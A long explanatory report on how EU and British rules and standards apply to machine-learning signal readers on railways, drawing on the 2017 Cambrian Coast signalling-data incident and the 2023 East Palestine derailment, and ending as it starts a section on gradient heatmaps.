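Article 4 covers training for all AI systems, whether or not they are high-risk. The original version, which applied from February 2025, required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's experience and the context of use, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Parliament and Council explain that a strict obligation did not suit every type of company and was a particular burden for small ones.

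Read literally, Article 2(2) of the AI Act also excludes high-risk railway systems from Article 4, on AI literacy. Oddly, a railway company would then have to support AI literacy among staff who use a chatbot for office work but not, under the Act, among those who supervise a system that reads signals. Article 6(1) does not classify anything as high-risk until August 2028, so a company would be unwise to rely on the exclusion before then. The exclusion makes little practical difference, because railway law on competence is stricter.

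### Trials on real lines

The Omnibus also added Article 60a, one of the few provisions that apply directly to rail. It lets member states allow trials under real conditions of high-risk systems in Section B products, to check the systems against Articles 8 to 15. The member state must first adopt a framework and notify the Commission. The provider then agrees a test plan with the competent authority.

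The Parliament and Council take most of the conditions from Article 60, the Act's general rule on trials. One requires suitably qualified people, with the necessary training and authority, to oversee the trial. They leave out the condition that people must be able to reverse and disregard the system's decisions, probably because nobody can undo an emergency brake application. A trial may last six months and can be extended once for another six months.

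Trials on this scale could show how well operators judge a model's outputs, but they would do little to prove a very low failure rate. Ten trains running day and night for a year without a dangerous failure would collect 87,600 hours. By the 3/n rule, this would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is more than 300 times the target of 10⁻⁷ for critical accidents.

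### The risk assessment that already applies

A railway company must consider Regulation 402/2013 before it introduces a machine-learning model that reads signals, even though the regulation does not mention machine learning. Whoever proposes a technical, operational or organisational change that affects safety must decide whether the change is significant. The criteria include the consequences of failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, and how easily the company can monitor or reverse it. If the change is significant, the proposer must identify the hazards, choose measures to control them and record both. An independent assessment body then examines how the proposer applied this process and whether the results are sound.

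Retraining a model also counts as a change. When a company assesses whether a new version is a significant change, the regulation requires it to consider recent safety-related changes that it did not judge significant at the time. A series of updates could therefore trigger a full assessment, even if each version differs only slightly from the last.

The regulation's definition of a technical system includes the design of the interface with people but excludes the people and their actions. A numerical target for the system therefore does not cover the operator who checks its output. If the safety case relies on that operator to catch errors, the check is a safety measure, and the proposer has to show that it is in place and works. On this reading, part of R4 is already law for any advisory system whose introduction counts as a significant change.

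The independent assessor is a safeguard, but possibly a weak one for learned models. The regulation requires assessors to be competent in risk management and in the relevant part of the railway. An assessor could meet both requirements without being able to tell whether a training dataset is adequate.

### Staff competence

Regulation 2018/762 sets out what a railway company or infrastructure manager must include in its safety management system, the procedures it uses to control risks. Companies need an approved system to obtain a safety certificate or authorisation, and national authorities such as EPSF supervise the system afterwards.

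The company must ensure that staff whose work affects safety are competent. It has to identify the skills each task requires, including non-technical ones, train staff in those skills, and reassess staff periodically. Where relevant, the training must prepare staff for normal, degraded and emergency operation. It seems reasonable to treat a model giving wrong outputs as degraded operation, in which case staff would practise with false alarms and missed detections as well as learn to use the screens. The regulation also requires a systematic approach to human factors, including the limits of human performance when people use equipment.

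This duty is stronger than the one in Article 4 of the AI Act, because the company must ensure competence rather than just support its development. It also overlaps with Article 26, so the absence of that article from rail law matters less. The weakness is that the company itself identifies the required skills. If it does not recognise that judging a model's output is a separate skill, its procedures can look complete even though nobody learns that skill. EPSF could raise this in an audit today, without waiting for a rule on AI.

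Britain has similar duties outside the AI Act. It kept Regulation 402/2013 in domestic law after leaving the European Union, and its 2006 railway safety regulations restrict safety-critical work, such as signalling, to people whom an assessor has found competent and fit.

### The software standards

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, publishes the standards that railway software developers follow. EN 50128, from 2011, mentioned artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults and rated it "not recommended" for functions at all four safety integrity levels. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), which is EN 50716, replaced it. Such a standard is not binding by itself, but a technical specification or a contract can make it binding. Genorma's *EN 50716:2023* (2023) lists EN 50716 as a harmonised standard under the interoperability directive, so following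 it helps a manufacturer show compliance.

The new standard has an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in Table A.3, which rates software design techniques. Critical Software's *AI in Railway Software*, a supplier's white paper, describes the table as prohibiting machine learning at any safety integrity level. That is probably too strong, because the lowest rating in these standards is "not recommended", and a developer who uses such a technique must justify it in writing. For the least demanding category, Basic Integrity, the table has a dash, which means no recommendation for or against.

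CENELEC is drafting an amendment to EN 50716:2023. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026), a notice from the Estonian standards body, describes plans to acknowledge the potential of machine learning in work that is not safety-critical and to give examples. DIN, the German standards institute, explains in *Railway Applications* (2026) that the amendment adds no technical requirements and mainly concerns AI tools used during software development. The amendment may therefore help an engineer who wants to generate test cases with a language model, but it would not give an assessor a method for approving a machine learning model that reads signals. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* (2026) records that the draft went out for comment on 3 April 2026 and gives 25 April 2027 as the publication date.

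### Binding, pending and advisory rules

The table shows the position of a main-line railway company in the European Union in October 2026.

| Rule | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 402/2013 | Risk assessment and independent assessor | Binding |
| Regulation 2018/762 | Staff competence and human factors | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support for AI literacy | Binding, with doubt about high-risk railway systems |
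| AI Act, Article 60a | Trials on real lines | Optional for each member state |
| AI Act, Articles 12–14 | Logs, information and human oversight | Pending, with no date for rail |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers and retention of logs | Not directly applicable, and not covered by Article 106 |
| EN 50716 | Software development | Standard, binding only where a law or contract requires it |
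| Draft amendment to EN 50716 | AI tools in software development | Draft guidance |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Classification of high-risk systems | Draft guidance |
| EPSF's 2023 note | Accuracy, reproducibility and auditability | Guidance on what the authority expects |

The law is therefore much more developed on competence than on records. EPSF can already ask a railway company to prove that its staff can judge a model's output. But EPSF has to rely mainly on the risk assessment and its power to refuse authorisation if it wants to make a manufacturer store the images the model received.

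## Cambrian Coast line, 2017: signallers checking a display that was wrong

In October 2017, signallers in Wales checked that their system had reloaded its temporary speed restrictions after a restart. The screen showed every restriction in place, but the system was sending none of them to trains. The software contained no learned model, but the case is still useful because it shows that a check can fail when it shares a fault with the system, and that a failure is hard to explain without the right records.

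*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the missing restrictions and the wrong display to the same part of one program.

### How trains received their speed limits

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have used a pilot installation of the European train control system, which replaces lineside signals with a screen in the cab. A computer at Machynlleth, called the radio block centre, sends each train its permission to proceed and the speed limits ahead. Equipment on the train displays and enforces the limits.

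The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits when it restarted but lost temporary ones. Signallers entered the temporary limits at a terminal connected to a separate server, called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre and kept a copy. After a restart, GEST should have sent them again automatically.

At the time, the line had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings. They slowed trains so that people had enough warning to cross safely. The restrictions had no trackside signs because drivers could expect to see the limits in the cab.

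### The restart and the four trains

At about 23:10 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted itself because a train had requested a stretch of line already allocated to another train. Its designers had intended the restart as a safe response to such conflicts. It happened 10 to 12 times a year, and staff had a routine for it.

Before trains could move again, signallers had to compare the restrictions on the GEST screen with a printed list beside it. The screen showed green flags, which were supposed to mean that the radio block centre was applying the restrictions, and the button for resuming service was active. Trains began to move again at about 23:19.

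Passenger services started at 07:17 the next morning. Three trains passed over the affected line, and their drivers reported nothing. At about 10:02, a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with the information on his display, and a technician then found that no train was receiving temporary restrictions. There was no accident, and normal service resumed at 15:50.

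RAIB does not explain how the driver noticed. Drivers must read a weekly notice of temporary restrictions, and this one had been in place since 2014, so he may have remembered it. A driver's memory was independent of the faulty software, but it was not a dependable check, since three other drivers had reported nothing. RAIB notes that staff rely heavily on the speeds the system displays, which may override what they remember from the notices.

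### One fault behind the upload and the display

The European specification required the system to keep trains within their permitted speed at SIL 4, with a tolerable hazard rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The radio block centre met this level, but GEST was designed only for SIL 2. The supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), added the signallers' check to compensate for GEST's lower safety level.

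Appendix C of RAIB's report describes three threads, which are parts of the GEST program that ran at the same time. The Supervision thread communicated with the signallers' terminal, and another thread communicated with the radio block centre. The Operation thread carried data between the other two. It also compared the restrictions in the radio block centre with those the signallers had entered, and the result determined the colour of the flags.

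RAIB concluded that the Operation thread had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database. This had no visible effect at first, because the radio block centre still held the correct restrictions. The restart then exposed the fault:

1. The radio block centre lost its temporary restrictions.
2. The stopped thread did not send them again, so the radio block centre operated as if there were none.
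3. The same thread should have updated the signallers' terminal. It was designed to send only changes, so when it sent nothing, the terminal kept showing the old data.
4. The other two threads continued to exchange messages every half second, so the alarms on the communication links stayed silent. No alarm monitored the Operation thread.

### What an independent check requires

Let $U$ be a wrong upload and $M$ the event that signallers miss it. The probability of both is

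$$P(U \cap M) = P(U)\,P(M \mid U).$$

A SIL 2 function may fail dangerously up to once in a million hours. Reducing that to once in a billion hours would require signallers to catch about 999 out of 1,000 wrong uploads. That would be hard for people comparing a screen with a sheet of paper late at night, but conceivable if the screen is right. Once the Operation thread had stopped, the probability of signallers missing a wrong upload, $P(M \mid U)$, was effectively 1, because the screen showed the same green flags whether or not the upload had worked.

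More diligent signallers would therefore have reached the same conclusion, because the screen would have matched the list every time they compared the two.

The fault had other signs that the signallers' procedure did not cover. Normally the flags turned red, disappeared and came back green one by one. With the thread stopped, they all came back at once. An "unknown exception" message would also have appeared briefly on a screen in the equipment room, but nobody normally worked there, and neither the training nor the manual explained the message. Trying to enter a new restriction would have produced an error message, revealing the fault that the signallers could not find by reading the display.

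A check is independent only if its evidence reaches the person checking by a route that the suspected fault cannot affect. A second screen, or a second signaller at the same screen, would not have helped. RAIB suggests that the designers could have used separate data paths for the upload and the display, or monitored the Operation thread.

After the incident, when the system was restarted, staff at Machynlleth entered all restrictions by hand and ran a test train before resuming service. A later procedure required a second restart, after which staff confirmed the upload with a separate data logger. Maintenance staff also checked daily that trains were receiving the restrictions. In all these checks, staff examined what the radio block centre had received or sent instead of relying on the GEST display alone.

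Stewart (2020), writing for the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), Britain's rail regulator, compares the Cambrian line with HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel. On HS1, the interlocking, which is the safety equipment that controls routes, also stores the current restrictions. When the control system restarts, its display loads the restrictions from the interlocking, so old data does not remain on the screen.

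The same problem could affect someone checking a learned model. Suppose the video from a train's camera freezes just before a signal changes to red. The model would output "proceed", a heatmap would highlight the green lamp, and a remote operator would also see green. A running clock in the picture could reveal the freeze, but the operator would need another source, such as the interlocking, to find out what the signal was showing.

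### How the shared fault escaped review

Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the system and software requirements, and a team in Spain developed the software. One system requirement was for the radio block centre to send all its restrictions repeatedly and for the screen to update from them, but the software requirements had no corresponding item. Neither document explicitly required the upload and the display to use separate paths, and the validation test for the display did not cover a stopped thread.

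The safety case relied partly on a version of GEST that was still being developed for a French high-speed line. The French project later changed its radio block centre to keep temporary restrictions during a restart, so that track maintenance staff would not have to verify them each time. The change also removed the weakness that remained on the Cambrian lines.

Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, had asked for evidence of a full independent assessment of the French version, but it accepted an SNCF review that predated the change. An assessor of a learned model could make a similar mistake by accepting test results from another railway without checking that the model version, camera and scope of use were the same.

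Simon French, RAIB's Chief Inspector, said in a statement that it can be hard to know how each "black box" in a digital system works, especially if it was bought off the shelf or taken from another application. He added that such systems need to detect their own failures and report them to the signallers.

### Reconstructing the failure

On the morning of 20 October, a technician from Network Rail, which owns the line, worked with an Ansaldo STS support engineer to restore service. They had no instructions for locating this fault, so they improvised a series of tests on the two GEST servers, one of which was a standby:

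1. They took server 1 offline, emptied server 2's database and restarted server 2 so that it would copy the restrictions held by the radio block centre. It copied none, which confirmed that they were missing.
2. They put server 1 back in charge, restarted the radio block centre and ran a test train. The train received no restrictions, although the flags on the screen were green.
3. They reconnected server 2, which should have copied server 1's database, and restarted it. The "unknown exception" message appeared.
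4. They emptied server 1's database and restarted that server, which then worked.

The last test strongly suggested that the database was corrupt, but it also destroyed the evidence. Staff had saved data from the separate logger, but not a copy of the database or the GEST event log, which the system kept only if a user saved it. RAIB says the log would have shown whether the Operation thread had stopped, and a copy of the database would have shown whether it was corrupt. Neither company had told staff what to save, and these records had not been useful in earlier faults.

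Few of the original design records survived either, so Hitachi's engineers had to work out from the software itself how it operated. They built a replica of the Machynlleth system in a laboratory in France. When they deliberately stopped the Operation thread, the replica reproduced the combination of missing restrictions and green flags. None of the other failures they considered matched what had happened.

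They then looked for something that could stop the thread. The database stored each restriction in two forms, one measured in kilometres and the other from beacons on the track, and both were supposed to have the same identity code. If the codes did not match, the thread stopped during a server restart and produced the "unknown exception" message that the technician had seen.

This was strong evidence but not proof of what had happened in October. RAIB was certain that a corrupted database could cause the failure, but could not rule out a power supply fault, electromagnetic interference or a timing problem. The surviving logs showed a correct upload on 27 September, so any corruption must have happened later. RAIB could not tell whether it came from an accidental edit, a software error or a damaged disk. Investigators can use a replica to show that a cause is possible, but they need data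 from the event itself to confirm it.

### What the regulator recorded

RAIB recommended that Network Rail and Hitachi introduce a procedure to capture data after a failure on the Cambrian lines, with new equipment if appropriate. According to Stewart's 2020 letter, Network Rail replied that no suitable data logger existed and that adding one as a separate project would be slow and expensive. Hitachi was to develop one as part of a later upgrade.

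Stewart (2021) recorded the recommendation as implemented on the basis of a maintenance instruction. The instruction tells staff how to save data before they restart the system after a dangerous failure, because the system does not keep this data automatically. This would have helped on 20 October, when staff already knew something was wrong. It is less useful when the software restarts itself and nobody suspects a fault. Saving the data also takes staff time while trains are waiting.

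The technical remedy was more complete. Stewart (2024) reported that the radio block centre had kept temporary restrictions in permanent memory since May 2022, and that tests had shown the 2017 failure could not recur. ORR noted that testing cannot fully guarantee software, so the main evidence for its integrity was compliance with European development standards. Compliance with those standards does not yet provide the same assurance for a learned model.

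Stewart (2023) described a new British standard for companies that buy safety-critical software. Network Rail's licence requires it to follow this standard or an equivalent. RAIB had asked that such a procedure cover how data is recorded and kept for investigations. Hitachi also reviewed its safety processes, and the industry published a library of case studies, mostly from outside rail. Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a short set of slides on the incident, sorts the causes into design and process issues but leaves out the lost data.

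ORR has closed all five recommendations. According to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023), "closed" means that ORR has seen evidence of action or a justification for taking none, so a company may not have done everything RAIB suggested.

### What it would take to replay a model's output

Hitachi's engineers could study the GEST program to work out how it might fail. If the faulty component had been an inference model, its parameters would have told them much less, and they would have depended more on rerunning it with the original data. EPSF's R3 requires such a replay to be possible. For a model that reads camera images, the record would need to include:

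| Data | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Model version and a checksum of its parameters | The version identifies the model that engineers installed. The checksum, a short code calculated from the parameters, can reveal corruption. |
| Preprocessing software and settings | Different cropping, resizing or brightness settings can change the model's input. |
| Raw image | It shows whether dirt, glare or a camera fault affected the picture. |
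| Processed image | It is the exact input that the model received. |
| Earlier images or saved internal state | A model that tracks objects cannot repeat its output without them. |
| Synchronised clock times | They put the image, output and braking in the right order. |
| Hardware and software configuration | Different chips and software libraries can produce slightly different numbers. |
| Original scores, output and operator's display | Investigators can compare the replay with what happened on the train. |

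An uncompressed high-definition colour image is about 6 MB, so storing ten images a second would take about 224 GB an hour. Most video compression methods alter the picture slightly, so a replay from the compressed version might differ from the original. Engineers could avoid this by using lossless compression, or by compressing each image first and giving the model the same version they store.

A recorder could also save space by overwriting old images, but it might then erase the evidence before anyone notices a problem. After the East Palestine derailment in 2023, investigators lost recordings to overwriting. On the Cambrian lines, almost eleven hours passed between the restart and the driver's report, so a recorder that kept only the last hour would have lost the crucial period. Saving images automatically after an emergency stop would not solve this, because the train may not brake at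 all after a missed detection.

Even with the same model and image, a replay may not match the original run exactly. *Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) explains that chips and software can round calculations differently, although small differences will probably disappear when the model converts its scores into a label such as "stop". *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a language model's internal values were identical in ten runs on the same type of graphics chip, and also matched across different products with the same chip architecture. Investigators may therefore not need the train's own computer if they can find a sufficiently similar one and use the same software settings.

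*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) describes how small rounding errors in 16-bit calculations can build up through a language model until its answer changes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends integer calculations with a consistent precision as the simplest way to avoid some of these differences. It also warns that the result can change when an input is processed in a batch with others, or when a manufacturing defect or cosmic rays cause a hardware error.

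A signal reader chooses between far fewer outputs than a language model, so most replays would probably give the same label. The difficult cases are when two labels have almost equal scores. If the train acted on "proceed" and the replay gives "stop", investigators need the original scores to tell whether a rounding difference could explain the change or they should look for a fault in the train's hardware.

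## East Palestine, 2023: one analyst monitoring bearing alerts

Norfolk Southern, a large American freight railway, used a computer system to identify overheating wheel bearings on its trains. According to investigators, the system checked readings from trackside detectors against set thresholds and looked for trends. The case shows how people handle an algorithm's alerts while trains are moving, and how a good explanation of an alert can still mislead.

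On 3 February 2023, one of the company's trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a bearing failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, including 11 tank cars of hazardous materials. Three of the tank cars broke open and fed a fire, and about 2,100 residents were under an evacuation order for five days. A detector had registered the bearing's rising temperature 41 minutes before the derailment. The system sent an alert to the company's monitoring desk, but the only analyst on duty did not notice it.

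Two federal agencies investigated the derailment. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and makes recommendations, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) regulates railway safety. The NTSB's final report, *Norfolk Southern Railway Derailment and Hazardous Materials Release* (2024), and the FRA's report from the same month agree on most of the events but differ on some details of the alert rules.

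### How the alerts worked

A wheel bearing lets the axle turn freely. If the parts inside begin to rub, friction heats the bearing and breaks down its lubricant. Eventually the bearing seizes and the end of the axle breaks off. Investigators told Roll Call (2024) that failed bearings are the most common mechanical cause of train accidents.

A hot bearing detector stands beside the track and uses infrared sensors to measure the surface temperature of each bearing as the train passes. The system then compares this with the air temperature. A healthy bearing is typically 20–25°F (11–14°C) warmer than the air. Norfolk Southern's detectors were on average 13.9 miles apart, so a train at 40 mph would run for about 21 minutes between measurements.

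The NTSB's final report describes two kinds of bearing warning. If a bearing was at least 170°F above air temperature, the crew heard an alarm over the radio. An algorithm also combined readings from several detectors and sent alerts to the monitoring desk, starting at 90°F above air temperature if other conditions were met. The analyst had to stop the train for a critical alert but not for a non-critical one.

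FRA lists the patterns that the system looked for:

- a bearing more than 200°F above air temperature, which produced a critical alert;
- a bearing between 170°F and 200°F above air temperature;
- a bearing at least 115°F hotter than the one at the other end of its axle;
- a rising trend over several detectors, or a sudden jump between two of them.

FRA writes that readings between 170°F and 200°F went only to the desk, whereas the NTSB writes that they were radioed to the crew. The difference did not affect the outcome, because no detector recorded a temperature in that range.

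### From Sebring to East Palestine

The train passed 11 detectors in about its last 120 miles. The first nine measured the bearing at between 21°F and 44°F above air temperature, which is slightly warm at most, and none triggered an alert. The table begins with the ninth. The times are from the FRA; the NTSB reports that the train passed Sebring ten minutes earlier.

| Time | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
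| 7:47 pm | Sebring | The detector records 38°F (21°C) above air temperature. |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | The detector records 103°F (57°C), and the desk receives a non-critical alert. A security camera films fire and sparks coming from the bearing. |
| 8:46 pm | New Waterford | Another security camera films the bearing glowing. |
| 8:52:45 pm | East Palestine | The detector records 253°F (141°C), which triggers a critical alarm. |
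| 8:53:19 pm | East Palestine | The crew hears the alarm over the radio. |
| 8:54:23 pm | East Palestine | The train derails and its emergency brakes apply. |

The crew had about a minute between the alarm and the derailment. The engineer was already slowing the train for a red signal, but it weighed nearly 18,000 tons and could not stop in time. EPSF defines an output as accurate only if it arrives in time to be useful, so the East Palestine alarm would not count as accurate, even though it correctly identified a dangerous bearing.

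The alert at Salem came early enough, but its alert level was too low. At 103°F above air temperature, the bearing was well below the thresholds of 170°F and 200°F. It also could not have met the threshold of being 115°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of the axle unless that bearing was colder than the air. A trend alert required several high readings, and this was the first. The reading matched only the pattern for a sudden jump, so the system sent alert 953, "Bearing Temperature Spike".

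The two readings together gave more warning than the alert did. The bearing had warmed by 65°F in just under 11 miles. At that rate, it would pass 170°F about 11 miles after Salem, but the next detector was 19 miles away, so anyone who waited for another reading would probably get it late. This is easier to see in hindsight. Some bearings presumably produce one high reading and then cool down, so stopping a train for every jump would cause more false alarms.

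### What the analyst saw and did

The analyst told FRA that at about 8:13 pm he was dividing his attention between three critical alerts on other trains. He did not notice the one from Salem.

The system set the alert's level, and both agencies found that the analyst never saw the alert. Some press accounts imply that he looked at the reading and misjudged it. Good Morning America, for example, reported that he "deemed it non-critical". The difference matters for training, because a course on interpreting bearing temperatures might help an analyst who misjudges an alert but does little for one who is too busy to see it.

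Even if he had seen it, the company's rules would not have required him to stop the train. FRA lists three actions for a 953 alert: monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the network operations centre. The rules set no deadline for any of them and did not specify what the operations centre should do with the email. The system had no procedure for passing the alert to someone else if the analyst did not respond. An inspection was compulsory only after an 853 alert, "Condemnable Bearing", which required high readings from several detectors.

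PBS, reporting on the NTSB's hearing, said that the company's rules called for the analyst to take no action after a single high reading, but according to FRA he should at least have spoken to the crew. A call might have made a difference, because the burning bearing was only about a quarter of a mile behind the cab and the crew could have looked back or decided to stop. But FRA says only that the crew "may have identified" the failing bearing in time, even if an inspection had been compulsory.

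A 953 alert was in effect an "in doubt" verdict, one of the three that Boucault and colleagues propose, issued by the system itself. The company's assigned response was mostly to wait. The train took 39 minutes to reach the next detector, which is far longer than a driver has to check a signal and probably long enough to stop the train and inspect one bearing, if someone had started straight away.

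### A faithful explanation of a misleading reading

The level of the Salem alert was easy to explain. The bearing was 103°F above air temperature, and the reading had jumped since the last detector but had not reached any threshold for a stop. This explanation is faithful because these facts determined the output. An analyst could have checked every step by hand, which is rarely possible with a neural network.

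The bearing was on fire, but the detector recorded a temperature only 103°F above that of the air. If the air was at freezing point, that reading would mean a surface temperature of 135°F (57°C), which is too cool for a bearing to throw sparks. The NTSB's staff concluded that the detector did not get an accurate reading, as Fortune (2024) reported from the hearing.

The detector was working, although Roll Call described it as faulty. FRA, the railway company and the manufacturer tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine and found that all three worked as intended and that their calibration was up to date. The NTSB's summary, *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024), refers instead to how difficult it is to measure the temperature inside a bearing. An infrared sensor beside the track sees only part of the outside of the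 bearing, for a moment, as the wheel goes by.

Suppose that $T$ is the bearing's true temperature above the air and $e$ is the amount by which the detector falls short. The reading $r$ and the alert level $L$ are then

$$r = T - e, \qquad L = f(r),$$

where $f$ stands for the alert rules. An explanation of the alert describes $f$ and $r$. The error $e$ does not appear in the explanation, because the rules never used it. An analyst could suspect an error if the reading were absurd, such as a bearing far colder than the air, but 103°F was entirely plausible.

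A counterfactual explanation would have had the same limitation. It could have correctly shown that a reading of 170°F would have triggered an alarm to the crew, but not that the bearing was already that hot. The problem also applies to a learned model that reads signals. If a tinted windscreen changes the colour of a lamp, a heatmap may still correctly centre on the lamp while the model outputs the wrong colour.

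To find such an error, someone has to compare the reading with another source. The explanation can show which input to check. At Salem, the alert depended on one reading of one bearing, so an analyst checking it would need to look for other evidence of how hot that bearing was.

Some of the possible sources were better than others:

- **The bearing at the other end of the axle.** Comparing the two can show that one is unusually warm. But the detector measures both in the same way, so it may understate both.
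- **The next detector.** This is a separate device, and its reading would reveal a calibration fault at Salem. It still uses infrared on the outside of the bearing, and the train reached it too late.
- **An acoustic detector.** This listens for the noise of a damaged bearing and does not depend on temperature. FRA notes that such detectors are newer and that railways have them in only a few places.
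- **The security cameras.** They showed the fire clearly, but they did not belong to Norfolk Southern, which had no access to the footage before the derailment.
- **The crew.** They could look back along the train, but they had no particular reason to do so unless someone told them about the alert.

As on the Cambrian Coast line, whether a check is independent depends on the suspected fault. A second infrared detector is a good check for a broken sensor, but it shares the first detector's limits of infrared measurement. The crew and the cameras were the most useful sources for this failure, but the rules did not ensure that anyone would consult either.

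People who rely on expert advice can also lack a second source. Three days after the derailment, the local incident commander approved a plan to blow open five tank cars of vinyl chloride and burn the contents. The NTSB found that the plan was unnecessary and that Norfolk Southern's officials and contractors had given him incomplete and misleading information.

### One analyst for the whole network

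Norfolk Southern staffed the desk around the clock with one analyst per 12-hour shift, who worked from home and handled alerts from the entire network. According to PBS, the analyst on duty that night said he had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks and would run to get his lunch and quickly return to the screen. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said this was "certainly not a way to run a railroad".

A second analyst can greatly shorten the time an alert waits for attention. Suppose three critical alerts are already waiting when a non-critical one arrives, and each takes ten minutes to deal with. A single analyst reaches the fourth alert after 30 minutes, which on the night of the derailment would have left nine minutes before the train passed the East Palestine detector. With two analysts, the wait falls to ten minutes, because they deal with the first two alerts at the same time, and then one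 takes the third while the other takes the fourth.

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and the real delay could be longer. New critical alerts would go ahead of the non-critical one, which might never reach the front of the queue during a busy shift. An alert that nobody acts on can have the same effect as a missed detection. But because the system had issued an alert, the company could have set it to repeat the alert or send it to a supervisor if nobody answered within a few minutes.

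FRA concluded that having only one analyst on duty may have contributed to the alert going unnoticed, and that the desk's procedures may have contributed to the accident. It suggested staffing the desk for the "normal workload". That may not be enough, because the Salem alert arrived while the analyst was handling three critical alerts. A railway company would also need to know how often alerts arrive together and how long the least urgent one waits.

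The NTSB found that the crew did not receive an adequate warning because of the difficulty of measuring the bearing's temperature, the company's operating procedures and the distance between detectors. More analysts would not have solved any of these problems. A second analyst might have seen the alert and called the crew, but the rules would still have let the train continue, so staffing and procedures needed to change together.

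### Recommendations and changes

By the NTSB's hearing in June 2024, Norfolk Southern had increased its staffing to two people on duty and was trying for three, PBS reported. That makes it more likely that someone will see a non-critical alert, and it gives analysts a colleague to consult and a chance to take a break.

Fortune reports that railway companies across the industry also agreed to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing at least 170°F above air temperature. Neither change seems likely to have prevented this derailment. Norfolk Southern's average spacing was already 13.9 miles, and an average still allows a gap of 19 miles like the one after Salem. The reading of 103°F was also far below the shared 170°F threshold.

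A limit on the longest gap between detectors might have helped more. If the reading rose steadily between Salem and East Palestine, a detector halfway would have recorded about 178°F, just high enough to stop the train, some 20 minutes before the derailment. However, a failing bearing may heat slowly at first and then much faster. The halfway reading would then have been lower, and the train would have kept going.

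A rule requiring an inspection after a large jump in bearing temperature would have covered the Salem reading without any new detectors. FRA considers this option in its analysis. The railway would have to stop more trains with sound bearings or find a less disruptive response, such as asking the crew to slow down and look back. Either way, it would need data on how often a jump like this leads to a failure.

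The NTSB recommended that FRA set standards for hot bearing detectors and rules on how railway companies respond to their warnings, according to Roll Call. At the time of the June 2024 hearing, federal law did not require the detectors, and each company chose its own alarm thresholds. Progressive Railroading reported the following month that FRA did not regulate where companies put detectors or how they maintained them, unless a detector was connected to the signalling system. FRA said it would use its existing powers "aggressively" in this area.

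In Europe, by contrast, a desk with one analyst and no procedure for unanswered alerts would be hard to defend in a risk assessment under Regulation 402/2013.

### The overwritten video

Investigators could reconstruct the alerts in detail because the readings from all 11 detectors had survived and anyone could reapply the alert rules to them. Less of the video from the locomotives survived.

On 5 February, two days after the derailment, Norfolk Southern removed the event recorder from the locomotives and gave the NTSB its data and some video. On 15 February, the NTSB asked for more video, covering the train's journey past the last four detectors. By then the company had put the locomotives back into service, and new recordings had replaced the old ones. FRA found that this did not break its regulations.

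The gap in the video began at about 7:13 pm, when the train passed the detector at Rootstown, more than an hour and a half before the derailment. That part of the journey may have seemed unimportant at first, since the crew heard no alarm until the final minutes. By the time investigators turned to the earlier readings and had a reason to want the video, it was too late to save it.

A company that keeps only the recorder data from the minutes around an accident is guessing which evidence will matter. It is safer to copy everything on the recorder, or replace its storage, before the locomotive leaves.

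On 20 July 2023, FRA wrote to the largest American freight railway companies about this problem. It said it expects them to preserve the data on any locomotive recording device active at the time of an accident until federal investigators have had a chance to review it.

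## Signal and obstacle recognition for driverless trains

Suppose a driverless train passes a red signal because its camera model classified the signal as "proceed", or hits a person the model did not detect. The analysis team replays the recorded image through the frozen model and gets the same wrong output, but still needs to find out why the model produced it.

When a model misreads a signal, the usual tool is a heatmap, which can show the team which parts of the image raised the score for "proceed". A missed person is harder because the model produced no detection to explain. However, many detectors propose a large number of boxes and then discard those that score below a threshold, which Andéol and colleagues set at 0.3 in their work on French signals. The team can look for a discarded box around the person. If there was one with a score of 0.28, the model came close to reporting the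 person, and the threshold is worth reviewing. If there was no box around the person, the team has to examine how the model processed that part of the image.

### Computing a heatmap by hiding patches

The simplest method is occlusion. The team covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the model again and notes how far the score falls. If $f(x)$ is the score for image $x$, and $x_{-P}$ is the same image with patch $P$ covered, the importance of the patch is

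$$A(P) = f(x) - f(x_{-P}).$$

The team repeats this for every patch and colours each one by its importance. An image of 1280 by 720 pixels has 576 patches of 40 by 40 pixels, so the model has to run 577 times, including once on the original, which is not a problem for a team that has days.

In this invented example, a model gave "proceed" a score of 0.92 at a red signal:

| Covered patch | Score for "proceed" | Importance |
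|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Mast | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Red lamp | 0.95 | −0.03 |
| Green shop sign behind the signal | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The shop sign accounts for most of the score. The red lamp has a small negative value, so it counted against "proceed", as it should, but far too little. The team could collect other images with green lights behind a red signal and see whether the model repeats the mistake.

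Occlusion can miss two causes of an output when either is enough to produce it. If there were two green shop signs and either was enough to produce "proceed", covering one would leave the score at 0.92, so both signs would get an importance of zero. Covering patches two at a time would reveal them, but 576 patches make 165,600 pairs to test.

### Computing a heatmap from gradients

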